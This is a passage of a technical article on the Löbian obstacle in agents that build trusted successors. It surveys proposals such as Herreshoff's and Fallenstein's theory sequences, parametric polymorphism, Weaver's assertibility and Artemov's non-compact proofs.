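Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence φ, and only line 7 uses the assumption. When φ is 0 = 1, line 7 becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem.

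Only the construction of L depends on arithmetic, so the box in the argument can stand for things other than provability. *Löb-Safe Logics* applies the argument to standard logics of knowledge and belief. In S5, a common logic of knowledge, the box means "the agent knows that", and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know a falsehood. S5 also satisfies the Löb conditions, so it proves everything once the language contains self-referring sentences such as L. KD45, a logic of belief, allows false beliefs and requires only that the agent not believe a contradiction, but that is enough to cause the same inconsistency. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic of this family. The paper concludes that they are unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

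### Where the derivation breaks

Suppose the successor has received the request for a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and consider the wrong pair (5, 5). Line 2 of the trust derivation covers every action, so it includes this case:

If T proves that writing (5, 5) leads to G, then writing (5, 5) leads to G.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T proves that writing (5, 5) leads to G. But T proves that writing (5, 5) does not lead to G, since 5 + 5 = 10. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove line 2, and the derivation fails. The parent can still prove that the successor will write only pairs that T proves correct, but it cannot prove that those pairs will be correct, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

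T proves directly that (2, 6) leads to G, so "if provable, then true" follows trivially for that pair. T cannot prove this implication for the wrong actions, which are the ones the parent needs to rule out.

Adding the missing axioms to T makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares explain that a theory can extend ZFC and contain its own soundness schema, but Löb's theorem then applies to every sentence in the schema. The theory would prove, for example, that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. A verifier using this theory would accept any action if the suggester found the proof. The same axioms also support an argument for putting off a task forever, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

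The obstacle is no reason to think that the successor is dangerous. Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC is consistent, and someone who also believes that its theorems are true can accept line 2 and everything that follows from it. Fallenstein and Soares use this argument, in ordinary mathematical prose, to justify their own design. They want the agent to be able to justify its successor in the same way, but an agent that believes only what it can prove in ZFC cannot make the argument. Since keeping its present code also counts as choosing a successor, the agent cannot use the argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

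Work on self-improving AI still treats the obstacle as a real limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as the reason a successor whose structure has changed cannot be fully certified. The paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period.

### Why a longer search does not help

If T is consistent, line 2 has no proof of any length, so neither a faster computer nor a better search method would find one.

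A provability oracle would help only by changing what the parent believes. The parent could ask whether T proves 0 = 1, receive the answer "no" and adopt "T is consistent" as a new axiom. This is enough in the register example. Because T proves that (5, 5) is wrong, a consistent T can't also prove that it is right, and the same is true of every other wrong pair. But the parent now reasons in a stronger theory than its successor. If the successor adopts the axiom too, the same obstacle arises for the enlarged theory.

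*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a different limit, which comes from computation. It considers a certifier, a program that always answers yes or no when asked whether program q is an improvement on program p. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Given a program p that scores 0, we can write a program q that runs the certifier on p and q, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the certifier approves q, it is wrong because q also scores 0, and if it rejects q, it blocks a real improvement. No certifier can therefore approve all improvements and nothing else.

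This result is tolerable for a cautious certifier, which can reject doubtful programs even if it misses some improvements. The verifier in the suggester–verifier design does this. The Löbian obstacle is more damaging because the parent must reject ordinary designs as well as programs contrived to defeat it.

### A weaker theory for each successor

Löb's theorem applies when a theory proves the soundness schema for itself, but a stronger theory can prove the schema for a weaker one. For example, ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, can prove it for Peano arithmetic (PA). ZF can describe the natural numbers as a set, and prove that each axiom of PA is true of them and that the rules of inference preserve truth. So ZF proves that whatever PA proves is true of the natural numbers.

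A parent that reasons in ZF can therefore approve a successor that reasons in PA. Line 2 becomes "if PA proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G", which the parent can prove as long as its goal can be stated in arithmetic, and the rest of the derivation still holds. The drawback is that if the successor builds another agent by the same argument, it must choose a theory weaker than PA.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss a way to let an agent approve more generations of successors. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ consists of T₀ and the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ consists of T₁ and the schema for T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. A parent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀. It can still take ordinary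 actions it can prove are good, but it can't use the argument to justify another rewrite.

The agent also loses some of its ability to reason at each step down. The hydra game gives an example. The hydra is a finite tree, and the player cuts off one head each turn. After most cuts, copies of part of the damaged branch grow back, so the hydra may have far more heads than before. Even so, every strategy eventually kills every hydra. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, such as 3, but not for all heights at once.

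If we add to PA the soundness schema for PA, the larger theory can prove the general result. The schema has to take the form Fallenstein and Soares use, in which one axiom covers every number n: if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). PA can prove that it has a proof for each height, and together with the new axiom, this implies that hydras of every height die. Suppose a machine is to fight a hydra of unknown height and sound a bell when it wins. A parent using the larger theory can prove that the bell will sound, but its successor using PA cannot.

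An agent that starts with a theory above all the numbered ones will still run out of theories eventually. The ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers, and ω + 1 comes after ω. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ with n finite. It includes the soundness schema for each of these theories, so a parent using T_ω can approve a successor using, for example, T₁₀₀₀. But the parent must pick some finite n for its successor, and that choice fixes the number of remaining rewrites.

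Starting from a larger ordinal does not help. From ω + 5, the agent could go down to ω in five rewrites, but the next one would again bring it to a finite number. The chain must end whatever ordinal it starts from, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and in an endless chain of weaker and weaker theories each ordinal would be followed by a smaller one. The parent can therefore make the chain any finite length, but not endless. Later constructions reverse the order so that the numbers go up.

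### Three demands that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that the obstacle arises only when we require three things of the parent at once, one of which is that it follow the Vingean principle. Without that requirement, the parent could derive the successor's exact action, as it can for the successor that writes (2, 6), and would not need the soundness schema.

They also demand tiling, meaning that an agent should be able to approve successors of the same design as itself, generation after generation, like identical tiles covering a floor. The descending chain of theories does not meet this demand because, although its agents all have a suggester and a verifier, each verifier accepts proofs in a weaker theory than the one before.

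The remaining requirement is that the agent's reasoning be naturalistic, meaning that it must treat itself and its successor as parts of the environment. AIXI does not meet this requirement. It assumes that its future versions will act well, so it has nothing to prove about them. But its model of the world cannot represent a change to its own design, so it cannot consider whether to become a different agent.

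## Sequences of theories that let trust continue

Löb's theorem stops a parent from proving that a successor with the same theory reasons soundly, and the countdown from T₇ to T₀ allows only seven rewrites. Several researchers at MIRI looked for a way to continue the line of successors forever within formal logic. In their proposals, each agent has axioms that let it rely on the next agent's proofs but are weak enough to escape Löb's theorem. They also had to avoid making an agent trust its successors so readily that it might leave everything to them.

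### A button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, and it does not matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares use this example to show what goes wrong when the agent's theory T contains its own soundness schema. Pressing is worth 1 and is the agent's fallback action, so the agent may wait only if it has a proof in T that waiting is worth at least as much. The schema supplies one:

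1. If the agent waits now, its later self will either press the button at the next step or wait again.
2. If the later self presses, waiting now was worth 1.
3. If the later self waits, it has a proof in T that its waiting is worth at least 1.
4. By the soundness schema, that conclusion is true.
5. So waiting now is worth at least 1.

The verifier accepts this proof, so the agent waits. The same proof is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

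A theory with its own soundness schema is inconsistent, so it unsurprisingly supports a bad decision. But the argument needs only enough trust in a later reasoner. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of it caused trouble for two other attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of them based on probabilities. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't take step 4, so it presses the button at once. In this case the obstacle prevents the bad decision, and a good solution to the obstacle must still prevent it.

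A comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether the paradox is a real problem. Each agent passes the task of pressing a button to the next, and the argument never establishes that any agent presses it. This can happen only if agents can keep passing the task on forever. If each successor had to rank below its parent in an order with no endless descent, as in the countdown of theories, some agent would eventually press the button. That is correct, but the same order would also end the rewrites, so an agent with an endless line of successors needs some other protection against procrastination.

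### Herreshoff's descending sequence

An endless line of agents could use an infinite sequence of theories, numbered upward. In the simplest version, N₀ consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and the soundness schema for N₁, N₁ consists of PA and the schema for N₂, and so on. The first agent uses N₀, its successor uses N₁, and every later agent also has a theory to use.

The definition looks circular, because we need N₁ to write down the axioms of N₀, N₂ to write down those of N₁, and so on without end. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, as Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, explains. Unfortunately, every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let φ be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves φ:

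1. Each Nₙ contains PA, so it also proves φ. In particular, it proves that Nₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Each Nₙ has the soundness schema for Nₙ₊₁, so it proves that Nₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. So each Nₙ is inconsistent, which means that φ is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ. Since PA proves only truths, φ is true, and so all the theories are inconsistent.

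The argument depends on PA proving, as a single statement about all n, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result that no program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories containing PA if PA proves that the sequence descends in this way. But such sequences exist when PA cannot prove that they descend.

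Herreshoff's sequence meets this condition by making each soundness schema conditional. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for each sentence φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if Hₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular n, PA can prove or refute ψ(n) by decoding n and checking the result. If 7 does not encode a contradiction, PA proves ψ(7), and H₇ then proves the whole soundness schema for H₈. If ZF is consistent, the same holds for every other number, so an agent using Hₙ can approve a successor using Hₙ₊₁, and the line of successors never has to end. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for *every* n, since that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, so the argument against the simpler sequence does not apply here.

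To show that H₀ is consistent, we first suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Say that 1,000 is the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. PA can then refute ψ(1,000), so the extra axioms of H₁₀₀₀ have no effect and H₁₀₀₀ is just PA. H₉₉₉ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, H₉₉₈ adds the schema for H₉₉₉, and after a thousand steps we reach H₀. ZF can prove that all these theories are consistent, and the same reasoning works whatever the smallest number is. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, H₀ is consistent.

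Suppose H₀ were inconsistent. ZF would prove that it is, and from this would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because each theory in the sequence proves that the next is consistent. If H₁ were inconsistent, for example, H₀ would prove that as well and so contradict itself.

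### Why the theories in this sequence prove a falsehood

Although H₀ is consistent, it proves that some ψ(n) is false, which means that it proves ZF to be inconsistent. The proof resembles the agent's excuse for not pressing the button. Suppose Hₙ can prove that Hₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. There are two cases:

- If ψ(n) is false, n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is inconsistent.
- If ψ(n) is true, the soundness schema for Hₙ₊₁ applies, so whatever Hₙ₊₁ proves is true, and again ZF is inconsistent.

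In both cases, the proof in Hₙ relies on the next theory. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once, and Löb's theorem then removes the supposition, as it did for the simpler sequence. Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence therefore proves that ZF contains a contradiction, but none proves that a particular number encodes one. H₀ proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other individual case, and also proves that some case fails.

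This could lead a parent using H₀ to make a costly mistake. Suppose somebody offers it a machine that searches ZF for a contradiction and pays $20 if it finds one. The parent can prove that the machine will pay, but if ZF is consistent, the machine will run forever. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, notes that agents using Herreshoff's sequence also put off pressing the button forever.

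The fault extends beyond Herreshoff's condition. In *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an endless sequence contains PA and proves the next one sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models. A model is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Herreshoff's sequence, only an extra number could encode the contradiction in ZF. In the button example, somebody would press the button only at a time later than every ordinary time.

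Logicians had encountered the same construction outside AI. Łełyk and Walsh describe a sequence of theories by Albert Visser that uses the same condition about ZF. Each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. Visser's theories are also consistent but prove false sentences.

### Trusting only claims that a calculation could refute

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sequence of sound theories by asking each one to prove less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), replaces the soundness schema with a single statement of consistency. The theory Fₙ consists of PA and the axiom

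ψ(n) → Fₙ₊₁ is consistent,

where ψ(n) now refers to ZFC. The workshop summary calls this the consistency waterfall. The theories are consistent for much the same reason as Herreshoff's, and this time they are also sound. The only axiom Fₙ adds to PA states that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent (if ψ(n) holds), and Fₙ₊₁ *is* consistent, so the axiom is true.

If a parent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent, it can trust any claim the successor proves of the form "at every time, a certain checkable condition holds". Suppose a successor using F₁ proves that a shelf will stand at every time, but the shelf falls at step 300. If the environment follows computable rules, PA can prove that the shelf is down at step 300 by calculating the first 300 steps. F₁ contains PA, so it would prove both that the shelf stands at step 300 and that it doesn't. F₀ proves that F₁ is consistent, so a parent using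 F₀ can rule this out and conclude that the shelf will stand. Fallenstein's example of a goal of this form is "do not destroy the world".

The same reasoning does not work for the claim that somebody will eventually press the button. If nobody ever does, no finite calculation can reveal it, because the press might still come later. An agent using F₀ therefore can't justify waiting by appealing to its successor's consistency.

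Each successor is slightly weaker than its parent, because Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Fₙ₊₁ can't prove about itself. Yet this sequence can continue forever, whereas an earlier line of successors ended because each ordinal was smaller than the last. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal. These ordinals can't rise along Fallenstein's sequence and can't fall forever, so from some point on they stay the same. The theories still lose particular theorems after that point, but they no longer lose strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is the same from the beginning.

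### Discounted utility and more demanding goals

Many goals involve getting as much of something as possible over time, which does not look like a condition that must hold at every moment. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted utility nevertheless has the required form. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1 and a weight, and the weights shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. The parent compares the weighted total for an action with that for the fallback. The action is at least as good if the following holds for all steps s and s′:

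(action's total up to step s) + (all the weights after s) ≥ (fallback's total up to step s′)

The left side is the most the action could still be worth, because no later step can add more than its full weight. The right side is the least the fallback could be worth. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions, a machine can check any single case.

For example, let the weights be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which sum to 2. An action that earns 0.35 at every step is worth 0.70, and a fallback that earns 0.40 is worth 0.80. Counting from step 0, the action has earned 0.65625 by step 3, and the remaining weights sum to 0.125, so its total can be at most 0.78125. The fallback has already earned 0.7875 by step 5. This calculation refutes the false claim that the action is at least as good, so a parent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor on the comparison.

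Discounting also removes the indifference to delay that the procrastination paradox relies on. If pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it one step later is worth ½, waiting loses half the value. But discounting also means that events after some date hardly count. With these weights, everything after step 20 makes up less than a millionth of the total. Somebody who wants a civilisation to survive indefinitely may not accept a goal that places almost no value on its survival past step 20. A slower discount only makes that date later.

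A later result by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, cited by Łełyk and Walsh, extends this kind of trust to a stronger property than consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if it never proves a false claim of the form "at some time, a checkable condition holds". Any claim it proves of the form "every request gets an answer at some time" is then also true. The result is that a program can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent. In an environment with computable rules, a parent using such a sequence could therefore rightly trust its successor's proof that somebody will press the button.

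The next stronger property is 2-consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it never proves a false claim of the form "from some time on, a checkable condition always holds", such as "from some day on, the shelf will never fall". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that such sequences do exist under some ways of defining them, but no program can list them, so they would be of little use to an agent that has to write its successor's axioms into a program.

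### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein also found a way for every agent in the line to use the same theory. The idea is to add to PA a name, κ (the Greek letter kappa), for a number that the theory never identifies. The enlarged theory, K, has one further axiom for each formula φ:

If κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses K takes an action only after proving that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose such an agent wants to rewrite itself, which takes one step. It can approve a successor with exactly the same design:

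1. The parent proves directly that the rewriting step is safe.
2. The successor will act only on a proof in K that its action keeps things safe for κ steps. Otherwise it does nothing, which is harmless.
3. By the new axiom, if κ > 0, the successor's action keeps things safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. One step and κ − 1 further steps make κ steps, so the parent has met its own criterion.
5. If κ = 0, there are no steps to check.

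If κ were 10, the successor's proof would cover ten steps, and the parent would rely on nine of them. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor. Researchers first called this method parametric polymorphism and later model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of it in a theorem prover.

We can show by induction that K's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are trivially true, and so is everything K proves. Suppose that all of K's theorems are true when κ is 5. When κ is 6, each new axiom becomes "if K proves φ(κ), then φ(5)", which is what we just supposed. So K's axioms are true when κ is 6, and so are its theorems. The same step takes us from any number to the next.

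K escapes Löb's theorem because it cannot prove that κ > 0. When φ is 0 = 1, the new axiom states that if κ > 0, K is consistent. If K proved that κ > 0, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

This gap also prevents procrastination. If the goal is for somebody to press the button within κ steps, pressing it immediately succeeds whatever κ is, but waiting fails if κ is 0. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button immediately.

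Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who presented the method in their 2013 paper, questioned what it could mean for an agent to believe K. We can test a parent's belief that a shelf will stand for ten steps by waiting ten steps. No observation could test the belief that the shelf will stand for κ steps, because κ isn't any particular number. From outside K, we can read each theorem as a claim about every number, so that "safe for κ steps" means safe for as long as we like. The agent can't read its own theorems this way, because an axiom stating "if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n) for every n" would again let K prove its own consistency. The designers therefore have a stronger reason to trust the agent than the agent can have to trust its successor.

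A similar result holds for knowledge. *Self-referential theories* (2020) discusses idealised machines that know only truths and can reason about themselves. Such a machine can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. But William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that it can know it is truthful and has *some* code, as long as it doesn't know which. An agent using K, by contrast, may know its code but must not know what κ is.

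### Agents that prefer to replace themselves

The proposals differ most in whether an agent can accept its own present design. The table is based on the assumptions that standard set theory is sound and, for the sequence of sound theories, that the goal has the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds".

| Proposal | Same theory throughout | True in the standard numbers | Avoids procrastination | Trusts an exact copy of itself |
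|---|---|---|---|---|
| T with its own soundness schema | Yes | No, T is inconsistent | No | Yes |
| ZFC without the schema | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Countdown from T₇ to T₀ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herreshoff's sequence | No | No | No | No |
| Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes, for every value of κ | Yes | Yes, for later decisions |

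An agent that can't trust an exact copy of itself can't approve of leaving itself unchanged. If it must prove that the future is safe, it may do better to destroy itself, because it can prove that a switched-off machine will do no harm but can't prove the same of its own later decisions. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this the AI suicide problem.

Agents that use Herreshoff's or Fallenstein's sequence have a milder form of the problem. An agent using F₀ can approve a successor that differs from it only in using F₁, so it does not need to destroy itself. But it will want to make this change whenever it examines its own code, even if nothing is wrong with the code.

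An agent using K can leave itself unchanged. According to the workshop summary, Yudkowsky argued that this solves the problem in letter but not in spirit, because the agent trusts its copy only because the copy exists later in time. Other agents rewrite themselves to use the next theory, while for this agent the passage of time makes the equivalent change, from κ to κ − 1.

The workshop's imitation problem shows this limitation. An agent faces a difficult decision and sees that a copy of itself, in the same situation, has already worked out what to do. Taking the same action would save a lot of computation. But the copy's proof covers κ steps, and the agent can rely on only κ − 1 of them. Its own criterion requires κ, so it has to do the work again.

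A comment on the summary argues that the agent is right to refuse. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent that it is about to take a certain action. If the agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, it will conclude that this one is safe and take it, though nobody has checked. The same reasoning would approve any action the predictor named. As in the button example, each judgement relies on another, and nobody checks the action itself. The summary's author responded by requiring that the copy has made its decision independently, or at least that any chain of imitation starts with an agent that has.

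An agent can find it harder to trust its past reasoning than its future reasoning. In the workshop's notebook problem, an agent runs short of memory, writes down a theorem it has proved and reads the note a week later. It can conclude that it once had a proof, but not that the theorem is true. Fallenstein's sequence does not help in general, because it lets an agent trust only later theories in the sequence. If the agent wrote the note using F₀ and reads it using F₁, it would have to trust a theory stronger than its own, and F₁ cannot prove that F₀ is consistent.

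An agent that knew every logical truth would not need the notebook, because it would not have to rely on anybody's proofs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about such an agent. The agent follows Updateless Decision Theory 1.0, which means that it judges each action by its initial probabilities and does not update them on what it observes. If those probabilities are coherent, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But by assuming that the agent knows every logical truth, the theorem avoids the difficulty that the sequences of theories address.

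## Trusting proofs without a proof that they are sound

The sequences of theories were designed to let a parent prove that its successor's reasoning can be trusted. People rarely demand such a proof for their own reasoning. A mathematician who finds a theorem in her old notes uses it without first proving that her axioms are sound. Several logicians and philosophers have asked whether an agent could be warranted in doing the same. Some of them keep the agent's theory but relax its criterion for acting, so that it can act on less than a direct proof.

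### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. Both reason in T. The assistant reports a proof of φ, the sentence the agent needs before it may act. The agent knows how the assistant works, so it can prove □φ, but it can't infer φ from □φ. It must therefore check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will pass.

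A simple remedy is to let the agent act on a proof of □φ wherever a proof of φ would be enough, and to do the same for □□φ, □□□φ and so on. The agent does not add "if □φ, then φ" to its axioms, so it avoids the contradiction that would otherwise follow from Löb's theorem.

If T is sound, a proof of □φ means that φ has a proof, which an unlimited search would find. For an unlimited parent, this rule therefore only saves work, though it can save a lot, because a short argument may show that an extremely long proof exists.

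The rule is dangerous if T is consistent but unsound. Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Since T contains PA, T also proves that T itself is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in T. So T proves □(writing (5, 5) leads to G), even though it also proves that writing (5, 5) does not lead to G. An agent that required direct proofs would not write this pair, but an agent using the new rule could write it and lose $1,000.

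### The notebook and the copy

The rule solves the notebook problem, in which an agent reads a week-old note of a theorem it once proved. Suppose the theorem φ is that a shelf can bear 40 kilograms, and the agent can prove that if φ is true, stacking some boxes there is safe. If it can also establish that its notes are reliable, it reasons as follows:

1. □φ, from the note.
2. □(φ → stacking is safe), by necessitation.
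3. □(stacking is safe), by axiom K.

The agent may act on line 3. If the note had recorded only a proof that φ was provable, lines 1 and 3 would each have two boxes, and the agent could still act.

The rule fails when the agent sees a copy of itself take an action. The copy follows the same rule, so it must have proved that the action is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. As *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* explains, the agent can prove that *some* number of boxes is correct, but it can't tell which, and the rule requires a particular number. We could also let the agent act on "for some number of boxes", but then the copy could have done the same, and the agent would have to allow for that.

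*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an essay written during a MIRI workshop, defends the agent's refusal with a story. A young mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor accepts it, and she has checked that her advisor reasons in the same system as she does and states only theorems the advisor has proved. The advisor accepted the theorem from her own advisor on the same grounds, and the chain goes back forever, so everyone in it has a reason to accept the theorem even though nobody has ever worked out the proof.

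Counting boxes prevents this. If a machine displays a theorem with the number 1,585, it may have relied on another machine that displayed 1,584, but the chain must end at a machine that proved the theorem directly. An agent could therefore imitate a copy that announced its number. Without the number, the agent can't rule out a chain like the advisors', in which nobody has checked the action.

The essay argues that the endless chain of advisors matters even if our world is finite and no real chain is endless, because T can describe infinite worlds and a sound method of reasoning has to work in them too. If the advisors used a theory with its own soundness schema, their story could be turned into a formal proof that the theory is inconsistent.

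Like the agent watching its copy, a parent doesn't know how many boxes its successor's future proofs will involve. A parent that accepts up to six boxes could build a successor that accepts at most five, but this starts another countdown, in which the limit falls with each generation.

### Assertibility

In some cases, no number of boxes is enough. Recall the successor that searches T for a proof of 0 = 1 and sets both registers to 1, at a cost of $1,000, if it finds one. Suppose somebody offers the parent $20 to switch it on. Let C be the sentence "the search never succeeds". T can prove

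C or □C,

because if the search did succeed, T would be inconsistent and would prove everything, including C. An agent that treats "provable" as being as good as "true" should now be willing to act. But if T is sound, it proves neither C nor □C, nor C with any other number of boxes.

Deleting all the boxes would not work either. T can prove "if □(T is consistent), then □(0 = 1)", which is a form of Gödel's second theorem. Without the boxes, this becomes "if T is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false for any consistent T.

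Weaver instead adds a new term, "assertible", to the agent's language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular system. The main rules are:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both parts are, and "φ or ψ" exactly when at least one part is.
- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when every individual case is.
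- If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both assertible, so is ψ.

Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, in which "if φ, then ψ" means that any proof of φ can be turned into a proof of ψ. The first rule, "if φ, then φ is assertible", therefore means only that someone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as one. Weaver omits the reverse rule, "if φ is assertible, then φ". Accepting it would mean endorsing every justification in advance, including those that depend on the rule itself.

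The missing rule would also cause a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, the first rule would make it assertible, which contradicts L, so we can conclude "not L". With the missing rule, if L were assertible, it would be true. Since we have refuted L, it would follow that L is not assertible. But this is L itself, so we would have proved both L and its negation.

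Let T now include Weaver's rules and an axiom stating that its other axioms are assertible. Weaver shows that T can then prove that everything T proves is assertible. The agent may act on "φ is assertible" whenever it could act on φ. In the example, C is assertible if either C or □C is true. So T proves that C is assertible, and the parent can switch the successor on and collect $20.

This decision is correct only because T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, the search would succeed and cost the parent $1,000. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical axioms T starts from are true, T never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. If T included the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the parent could justify any action. The agent no longer has to prove that its theory is sound, but its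 designers still need a reason to believe that it is.

### Delegating actions to a second agent

These rules let an agent rely on an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver suggests that a self-modifying machine could stay within this limit if it were allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code. A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the parent must endorse all its later judgements in advance.

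For this case Weaver adds an endless list of numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one larger than the next. "Assertible twice over" means that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible. The parent acts only if it can prove that its action will make "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, while the successor needs κ₂ times. If the parent knows that the successor will act, it can reason as follows:

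1. The successor will have a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
2. Whatever is provable is assertible.
3. So switching the successor on makes the goal assertible κ₂ + 1 times over.
4. κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so the parent has met its own criterion.

The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, and all the agents use the same theory. But κ₁ cannot be an ordinary number, because repeatedly subtracting one from an ordinary number eventually takes it below zero. In the earlier method of proving safety for κ steps, by contrast, κ could stand for any number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

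### A separate proof for every case

Weaver's rule about "for every n" lets an agent act when T proves each case of a claim but not the general statement. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) argues that mathematicians already accept some collections of case-by-case proofs as proofs of the general statement. Artemov uses the term "selector" for a program that, given any number n, writes a proof in PA of F(n). If PA also proves that the selector always works, Artemov counts the selector and that proof together as a proof of "for every n, F(n)".

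Such a proof is compact if all the individual proofs can use the same finite list of axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction is a separate axiom for each property it applies to. Elijah Gadsby observed that a claim of this form has a compact proof exactly when PA proves the general statement in the ordinary way. Gödel's second theorem therefore rules out a compact proof in PA that PA is consistent, but Artemov argues that a non-compact one exists. His proof adapts Mostowski's 1952 theorem that, for every n, PA proves its first n axioms consistent. These proofs need more and more of the induction axioms as n grows.

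Selector proofs don't help a parent that must prove a general statement before acting. For any particular proof the parent can see, PA already proves "if this is a proof of φ, then φ", so the parent can accept the proof once a verifier has checked it. A selector could supply such a guarantee for each of the successor's proofs as it appeared, but the parent must decide before any of them exist. As Artemov explains, selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so they do not supply the general statement the parent needs.

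We could change the parent's criterion so that a selector proof was enough, but the parent would then depend on T's soundness, as it does under Weaver's rule. This is illustrated by a much simpler selector, which must prove, for each n, that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. The selector decodes n and, if n does not encode such a proof, writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does, the selector extends that proof of 0 = 1 into a proof of the required sentence, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that this method always produces a proof, so the method meets Artemov's definition. But it would also work for an inconsistent theory, so its success is no evidence that a theory is consistent.

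### Agents that may not know what they believe

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic of belief. Its two logics drop axiom 4, one of the conditions that lead to Löb's theorem, and keep the others, which are self-referring sentences, axiom K and necessitation. Under axiom 4, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. Without this axiom, an agent could believe that a shelf will hold but not believe that it has this belief.

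In exchange, the agent can believe that its own beliefs never contradict one another. It can also know that whatever it knows is true. It does not have to believe that all its beliefs amount to knowledge, a belief the paper regards as overconfident. In one logic, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The other logic weakens this condition, requiring only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know φ.

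Dropping axiom 4 does not make the paper's account of knowledge safe, however. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N":

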